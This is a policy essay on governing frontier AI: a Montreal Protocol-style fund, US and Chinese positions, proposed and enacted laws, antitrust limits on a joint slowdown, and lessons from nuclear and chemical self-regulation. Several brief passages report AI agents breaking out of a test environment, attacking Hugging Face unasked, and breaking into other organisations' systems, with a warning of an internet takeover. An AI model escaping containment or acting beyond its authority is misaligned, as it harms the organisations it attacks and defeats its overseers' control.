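The Montreal Protocol is among the most successful environmental agreements. Every UN member state has joined it, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it banned. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The protocol's fund contributed to this success, but so did its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out and the good substitutes that chemical companies developed.

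The fund did not always work. Russia and several other former communist countries counted as donors but often did not pay. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to end production. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists caught the violation because they could measure the gas in the air, but no similar test can detect a secret AI training run.

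### What an AI fund could copy

The ozone fund's equal seats and double majority would transfer easily to an AI fund. The AI fund could pay for national testing teams, tests in languages that developers neglect, and staff to handle incident reports. Like the ozone fund, it could cover only the extra cost of meeting a common standard. But AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of a chemical, so the fund would have to judge its projects by simpler results, such as whether a new institute had tested the models it promised to test.

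The payment formula would be harder to agree on. Under the current UN scale, the United States would pay about $22 million of a $100 million fund to which all countries contributed, and China would pay about $20 million. If countries paid according to their share of the largest AI supercomputers, the United States would owe about $75 million and China about $15 million. China also counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, and few donors would accept that status for the world's second-largest AI power.

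Developing countries would have less bargaining power than they had in the ozone negotiations. China and India could have kept making ozone-depleting chemicals, so donors needed their cooperation. Most countries cannot build a frontier model, and they can withhold little except their markets and sites for data centres. Even if developing countries won half the seats on the fund's board, every seat would still be held by a government. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also gives affected communities a seat on its board.

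### American opposition

The US government has rejected the idea. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back its use (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In November, President Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

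This is the strongest practical objection, since a fund without the United States would leave out most of the world's frontier AI. But American policy is less consistent than these speeches suggest. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States signed the summit's declaration with 91 other countries and organisations, after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. The United States also belongs to the testing network. The administration seems willing to join bodies that cannot give it orders, so common tests and voluntary payments may be possible.

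American governments have changed their minds before. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the ozone fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the London meeting, after the text made clear that the fund would not commit anyone to similar arrangements on other issues. But Bush had strong reasons to agree, because American chemical companies wanted the phase-out to apply to their foreign competitors, whereas Meta and Nvidia have lobbied against even a national regulator.

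Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, each country mainly needs assurance that the other will comply. Inspections of the kind Belfield proposes could provide some of that assurance, but both governments would have to let inspectors in.

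### China's complaint about exclusive clubs

China objects to groups it had no part in designing. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as part of the American-led Pax Silica initiative. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same objection applies to the testing network, which has never included China, and to Belfield's agency, which would probably ask China to accept rules that American allies had already written.

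China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) reports that its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy is among them. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* describes it as one of several parallel institutions led by Beijing. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some speakers considered it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments.

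The founders of an AI fund could address China's complaint by inviting it to negotiate before they fix the seats and payments. The ozone fund offers a precedent, since China and India helped to negotiate its rules in London before either had joined the protocol. Including China would slow the negotiations. Some American allies would also worry about espionage, but a fund for basic testing methods would not require anyone to share a model's inner workings.

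China might accept a narrow agenda. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that President Xi has called for a consensus-based global framework and warned that AI could escape human control. Asia Society is more cautious, because Chinese regulators still concentrate on political content and information security. It expects proposals to counter cyber, biological and chemical misuse to do better than proposals about loss of control. A common fund could start with tests for those forms of misuse, which American companies have promised to monitor under the White House Accord.

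### Slow ratification

A treaty may come too late, as the slow progress of the Council of Europe's AI treaty suggests. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, or 67 if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate voted for it, it would probably need about 11 Republican votes.

The Montreal Protocol entered into force less than 16 months after governments signed it, which is very fast for a treaty. But if the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will increase roughly five- to fifteenfold in that time. The models that negotiators wrote the rules for would no longer matter by the time the treaty took effect.

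Governments can avoid some of this delay. The ozone fund began work in 1991 as an interim fund, more than a year before the amendment that created it took effect. Members of the protocol can also vote by double majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. An AI treaty could fix the seats, payments and voting rules, and leave the tests to a committee that could update them every few months. Legislatures might hesitate to delegate so much power, but they could limit the committee to technical standards.

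Washington and Beijing are trying to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which would be quicker than a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed it with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September 2026, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. Lee and Hedlin see a more basic problem, which is that the two governments might not have the information to send even if both wanted to use the channel. No federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and in China several agencies share oversight.

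## The case for legislation instead of a bargain

Congress could require incident reports from every American developer, including any that refused to sign an accord. People who favour legislation think all AI safety rules should work this way. Elected bodies would write the rules, and every company that builds dangerous models would have to follow them, whether or not it consented.

An accord can only be as strict as its signatories allow. The White House Accord doesn't oblige anyone to stop training a dangerous model, and a company that disliked such a clause could have declined to sign. A legislature could impose the same rule even if that company lobbied against it.

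Some of the companies that legislation would bind support it in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He notes that Dario Amodei's worries led him to call for slower development but not to delay Anthropic's share listing.

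Supporters of legislation also worry that a signed accord gives legislators an excuse to wait, and that when they do act, they would probably use the signatories' text as their first draft. It would be hard to prove that the White House Accord has delayed legislation, though, because Congress hadn't passed a frontier AI law before it either.

### The main proposals and laws

In June 2026 two rival developers recommended legislation to Congress. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. In July members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). California, New York and the European Union already have AI laws.

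| Proposal or law | Who tests the models | Can the government stop a model? | Shared institutions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developers and independent evaluators | Yes, under the options it offers | A government agency, perhaps with a common fund for evaluators | Proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The federal testing centre, CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | No | A permanent CAISI that can give grants to assessors | Proposal |
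| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations with a federal licence | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | A new Commerce Department official for AI security | Introduced in July, not passed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | No | The incident channel, and plans for a public computing cluster | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | No | An oversight office in the financial services department | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
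| EU AI Act | Developers, and the European Commission's AI Office if it chooses | Yes | The AI Office, a scientific panel and an advisory forum | In force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |

OpenAI groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three have the same main requirements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique that takes its title from the blueprint, described the three in June as a mix of recent and pending laws.

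The EU's AI Act goes furthest of the laws in force. It applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and the AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But even the EU doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

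California's computing cluster, CalCompute, is meant to serve researchers and the public. It would be shared AI safety infrastructure if safety researchers could use it, but it depends on the legislature for funding.

### Whether the government can stop a release

Amodei wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His company's written framework is more cautious, offering legislators several options and suggesting they could start with a lighter version.

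The agency in Anthropic's framework could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court to do any of this and could not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, a reasonable concern after the sudden export controls of June 2026. But if a qualified evaluator missed a danger, the agency could do nothing about it.

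The evaluator's independence therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also raises the idea of paying them from a common industry fund. This would help, because an evaluator can become dependent on a company that pays it directly. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture might find it hard to tell such a large customer that its model was unsafe.

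OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan calls this closer to advisory than mandatory. The deadline rule is especially weak, because the agency would have the least control when it had the most models to check. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI would also keep companies liable for severe harm, which should discourage some recklessness, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

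The FRONTIER Act falls between the two companies' positions. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could also revoke the licence of a private tester whose work proved unreliable. Even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed this licensing model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

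All of these proposals focus on public release, although OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, before the model's release. On 30 November Amodei published a second outline that would cover the period before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he would require a risk assessment before a company trained an advanced model or used it in-house. He would also consider a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

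Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that their bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. That definition would probably start a long legal argument over whether some existing models already qualify.

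### Money, and the fate of state laws

Khan estimates that a draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million. That may not be enough even for testing roughly five frontier developers. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the whole budget would pay for 100 engineers and nothing else. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the office in charge of semiconductor subsidies, but Khan points out that such powers speed up hiring without closing the pay gap.

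Khan thinks there are so few developers that government staff could do the testing, which might be quicker and more independent than licensing private testers. Government staff would also have easier access to the classified information needed to test for biological and cyber risks. However, CAISI would have to hire many people from the companies it tested, and OpenAI's blueprint has no rules on conflicts of interest or on staff moving between CAISI and those companies.

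OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national system on the state laws and then preempt state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework, and only for specific functions such as testing. In his November essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposed weakening companies' liability in exchange for regulation.

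Anthropic's position is safer for the next few years. California's law works now, but there is no agreed way to measure two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Khan warns that if Congress preempted state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would apply. OpenAI's concern about conflicting state rules is legitimate, but Congress could delay preemption until the federal tests were ready.

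A law doesn't guarantee serious compliance, either. The same blog post complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California and kept a separate policy to guide what it really does. A company that did this could meet every legal requirement and reveal little.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Legislation can also order companies to do things that they may not legally agree to do in an accord. This legal limit on accords was only a theoretical problem until September 2026.

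On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow improvements in AI so that safety work could catch up. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a slightly more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

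His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Finally, those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He recognised that the second step was legally difficult and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

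Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The next day, Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology.

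On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers said that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down.

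The plaintiffs complain that rivals decided together to slow development. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous".

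That claim has a strong precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Public posts praising an essay may not be enough, since nobody named a speed limit or a starting date. The plaintiffs will also struggle to value the improvements the companies might otherwise have made. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

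### Agreeing on tests or agreeing to wait

Competing companies take much less legal risk when they agree on how to test models than when they agree to produce less. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against the harm to competition, and each company can still decide what to build and when to sell it. Courts may condemn an agreement to produce less without weighing its benefits.

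Five developers could probably adopt the same test for biological risks lawfully, particularly if other companies could use it. If the five also promised to wait 90 days after passing it before releasing their products, a court could see the joint delay as a limit on output. If Congress ordered the same wait, the companies would only be obeying the law.

Even uncertainty about the law can discourage cooperation, according to an article in Lawfare. The article treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case. It describes a leading developer that has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. Without legal cover, those competitors would take a risk just by negotiating the terms.

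There are three main ways to provide that cover. Amodei's narrow waiver would be the quickest. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but subscribers could still sue. A waiver protecting the companies from private lawsuits would need a statutory basis.

The Defense Production Act, which Thomas would use to set up a preliminary regulator, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, when they follow an agreement sponsored by the president. Before the president sponsors an agreement, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials then monitor the companies' meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

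This route looks promising for shared tests and incident reports. It is less certain for a slowdown, because the Act's main purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, not to hold back a technology the military wants. It would also require the support of President Trump, who on 14 September dismissed calls for a slowdown and mocked the idea of an industry asking for rules that would bankrupt it.

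Congress could instead pass a new antitrust exemption. It passed a similar one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, and that law is a good model for incident reporting. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for comparable legal certainty when developers share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, but not for permission to agree on a slowdown.

Even a narrow exemption would face opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law. But he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill to regulate AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Legislators who distrust the companies may find it easier to vote for a mandatory slowdown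 than to let the companies negotiate one.

Regulators enforcing a mandatory slowdown would still need something to measure. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to Amodei's comparison with the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, because satellites could count missiles, while there is no way to measure a rate of self-improvement. A waiting period would be simpler to enforce than a limit on that rate, especially with evaluators inside the companies to check when it began.

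The American Conservative objects that even a slowdown required by law would give established companies the kind of protection from competition that Ferguson warned about. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by exempting small start-ups. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But Khan notes that audits and evaluations burden a company moving up to the frontier, so the thresholds would only delay the problem for a successful start-up.

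### Why supporters of accords are unconvinced

Congress has many proposals for regulating AI but has not passed a law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. One would require a way to shut models down, and another would have a standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House then had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

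Even uncontroversial bills move slowly through Congress. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to make the federal testing centre permanent. It did so by voice vote, which usually means that few members objected. Four senators had to reintroduce the bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bill too.

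The Democratic majorities that take office in January will help, but Trump could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so supporters would need up to 31 House Republicans and about 11 Republican senators, the same number of senators they would need for a treaty.

A law can also take years to implement after it passes. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, for which officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later. Defining "critical safety incident" could delay an AI law in the same way. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because laws take time and AI advances quickly.

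This is a good argument for starting with an accord, but not for stopping there. Legislatures also aren't always slow. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

### Accords that become law

Some good safety laws began as voluntary standards. For decades, the companies that run North America's power grid could choose whether to follow NERC's reliability standards. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made such standards compulsory, and regulators could then approve rules that engineers had already been using.

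AI legislation has started to develop in a similar way. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California later required large developers to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and Amodei now wants a law that makes every frontier developer admit them. Companies have given evaluators less than the full access they voluntarily promised, according to thezvi, and legislators could fix this problem.

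Congress could apply the White House Accord's four layers of controls to every developer above a certain size and add penalties, a publication rule and a common standard for auditors. A company like Meta would then have to meet the requirements even if it refused to join an industry body. Several European governments already do this with wage agreements, extending them to employers that never signed.

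The main danger is that Congress, in drawing on the companies' experience, would also adopt their definitions. Khan warns that a neutral law becomes an industry regime if it depends on benchmarks that the industry wrote. Khan proposes that developers be allowed to contribute to the tests, that a public body have the final say, and that outsiders check the published methods. Affected groups would need more than this, because OpenAI's blueprint defines safety so narrowly that it leaves out fraud, discrimination and job losses.

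A law could also use a levy to raise the shared funding that the accord lacks. If roughly five frontier developers split CAISI's proposed $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is 2% of the $1 billion in research spending that Anthropic uses as one of its thresholds, so the companies could easily afford it.

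## What makes an accord last

In early December 2026 the White House Accord was about two months old, so it was too early to tell whether the six companies would keep to it. Older accords give better evidence, but survival alone is not enough. An accord lasts in a useful sense only if its parties still keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. The chemical industry's safety programme has run for more than 35 years, yet in its early years its members cut their pollution no faster than firms that never joined.

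Six things might help an accord last: a credible threat of something worse than the accord, quick detection of cheating, a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, funding that does not depend on goodwill each year, something to lose by leaving, and fixed dates for renegotiation. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, and the unions and employers of Ireland and the Netherlands have all signed accords with some of these features but not all of them.

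### Why a company might keep paying

In the earlier example of six firms and a testing fund, each firm gained 8 if all six paid, but a firm that stayed out while the other five paid gained 15. If the firms meet only once, a firm always gains more by staying out. But real companies deal with each other year after year, so they can respond when one stops paying. If the others stop paying for good as soon as they notice a cheat, the cheat gains 15 once and nothing afterwards.

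Whether that is a good deal depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *d* be the weight it gives to the next round. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 to the firm today, and the same gain a round later is worth 8.1. A firm that always pays, alongside five others that do the same, gets

8 + 8*d* + 8*d*² + … = 8 / (1 − *d*)

Paying is at least as good as cheating if 8 / (1 − *d*) is at least 15, which means *d* must be at least 7/15, or about 0.47.

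Slow detection raises this threshold. A firm that cheats undetected for two rounds collects 15 + 15*d*. Paying now beats cheating only if *d*² is at least 7/15, so the threshold rises to about 0.68. It is about 0.83 if cheating can go undetected for four rounds, and about 0.94 for 12 rounds. If rounds are monthly, 12 rounds is a year, and only an extremely patient firm would resist cheating for that long undetected.

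A penalty has the opposite effect. Cheating gains a firm 7 in a single round, so a fine of 7 cancels the gain, and anything higher makes paying the better choice even if the firms never meet again. If only half of all cheats get caught, the fine has to be twice as large. Smaller fines still help when the firms expect to meet again. For example, a fine of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.33 if every cheat is caught and fined.

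A firm that expects to win a race soon gives little weight to the fund's future benefits. Suppose a developer would normally give the next round's benefits a weight of 0.9, but thinks there is an even chance that by then it will be so far ahead that it no longer needs the fund. The weight falls to 0.45, just under the threshold, and the developer cheats. Developers have some reason to expect such a lead, because they increasingly use AI to build its successors and a small lead could grow quickly. An accord that would hold among electricity companies could therefore fail among AI developers, even with the same rules and fines.

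The calculation also assumes that the other five firms would wreck the fund, which is doubtful. Each of them still gains 5 if they carry on without the cheat and nothing if they stop, so they would probably carry on. The cheat would then collect 15 in every round and never have a reason to return. A penalty that does the other members little harm, such as a regulator's fine or exclusion from something the cheat needs, is much more credible.

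### A threat of something worse

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict rules from the regulator but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects all the plants. They had realised that an accident at one plant could close the rest. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, quotes the institute's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

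The companies also feared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Both dangers remained after the companies founded INPO, so they had a continuing reason to support it.

A government can create a similar threat on purpose. In November 1982 Dutch unions and employers reached an agreement in Wassenaar. Unemployment was rising fast, and Ruud Lubbers' new government had threatened to control wages by law, as Dutch governments had often done before. The unions accepted an end to automatic pay rises that matched inflation, and in return the employers agreed to negotiate shorter working hours. The text was only a recommendation to each industry's contract negotiators, but most contracts had suspended the automatic rises within about a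 year. In 1993 the government threatened another wage freeze, and the two sides reached another central agreement.

The chemical industry fared less well. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observe that the association worked on the programme around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. Congress then required companies to plan for chemical accidents in much the same way as Responsible Care did.

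The threat of legislation may have helped to produce Responsible Care, but it could do little to enforce the program once the law had passed. A threat can get an accord signed and then disappear because the legislature acts or loses interest, whereas the threat facing the nuclear operators persisted.

### Why weak parties sign

Social pacts are national agreements among government, employers and unions on wages and related policy. Research suggests that a government's weakness often explains these agreements better than its power to force reluctant unions and companies into them.

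Ireland is the standard case. In 1987 about 17% of its workforce was unemployed and the national debt was larger than a year's national income. Charles Haughey's new government had no majority in parliament. The unions had been losing members for years and worried that an Irish government might shut them out of national policy, as Margaret Thatcher's had in Britain. That October the government, unions and employers agreed on a three-year programme that limited most pay rises to about 2.5% a year. The government promised to cut income tax so that take-home pay could rise faster than wages.

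Lucio Baccaro and Sang-Hoon Lim compared Ireland with Italy and South Korea in 2007 and found that pacts began in all three when the government was too weak to push through reforms alone and union leaders were moderate enough to negotiate. Kerstin Hamann and John Kelly, who studied pacts across western Europe, stressed elections. A government that has to do something unpopular would like the unions to share responsibility for it before the next vote.

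Parties sign because they are weak, but weakness is a poor reason to expect them to stay, since a party's position can change at the next election. Baccaro and Lim thought that employers determined whether the pacts in Ireland, Italy and South Korea lasted. Irish employers came to value the pacts for holding down wage costs and wanted to renew them. Employers in Italy and South Korea saw less benefit and withdrew their support, and the pacts there did not become a regular way of making policy.

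The White House Accord fits this pattern fairly well. President Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when most voters wanted stricter limits on AI and several of the companies had just admitted their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both sides needed to show they were doing something. The companies will probably decide whether it lasts, as the employers did, and their support may fade if the public starts to worry about something else.

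### Quick detection of cheating

INPO's inspections are an example of serious detection. A team of about 20 people visits each site roughly every two years. Traditionally, a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were employees on loan from the companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants just for that visit. Nobody could inspect their own employer. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing and reviewing the report.

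Using other companies' staff helps because they know where a plant's managers would hide a problem, and they take home good ideas for their own plants. The industry expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

INPO's visits to a plant are two years apart, so in 2014 it began monitoring every plant's data continuously. Each monitoring leader follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline, and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. If a plant gets worse, INPO visits more often and helps write a recovery plan.

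Responsible Care had almost none of this in its first decade. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste either by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and had its chief executive sign the result.

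AI developers could only partly copy the exchange of inspectors. Nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions under regulated prices, so a visiting engineer from another company had little to steal. A Google engineer inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars, so a nonprofit like METR is a more realistic inspector. AI inspectors would also need to inspect more often, since a developer can train and release several models in the two years between INPO's main visits.

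### A penalty larger than the gain

INPO can make poor performance very unpleasant for chief executives, even though it cannot fine anyone. It grades each plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president has gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, though by 2010 no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

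Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners run for themselves, also receives INPO's evaluations and charges lower premiums to plants with better grades. If a member ignores INPO's advice, INPO can take the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO also makes sure that the NRC hears about any violation of federal rules.

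The companies took time to accept this. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO reported serious safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a restart plan, a panel INPO had assembled condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

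After that, other companies took INPO more seriously. But the executives left more than three years after the first reports, and the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for peer pressure backed by a regulator than for peer pressure alone.

Since the 1980s, US plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by about 2010 workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and there were no plants outside INPO to compare with. Progress has also slowed. INPO says its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures by 2030 "is proving to be challenging".

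There is a comparison group for the chemical industry. King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and checked whether each facility emitted more or less than that.

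Responsible Care had 130 members among these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar firms. In the simpler comparisons, they also improved more slowly than firms outside the programme. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore does not establish that the programme made firms worse, but no version of the analysis showed that it made them better. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

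The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those ten years, and firms outside Responsible Care did at least as well as its members. A member could still have credited the program for its own reductions. AI companies may soon be able to make similar claims about the White House Accord, and it will be worth comparing their record with that of developers that never signed it.

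Later estimates of the effect on pollution were worse. From 1988 to 2001, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not take part. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years, found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. That estimate accounts for firms choosing whether to join. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

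If the effect on accidents is real, self-interest is a likely explanation. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own workers, so the company has good reason to follow sensible advice about preventing one, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This would suggest that AI developers need little enforcement to make them protect their models from theft, but much more to make them spend money on dangers that mainly threaten outsiders.

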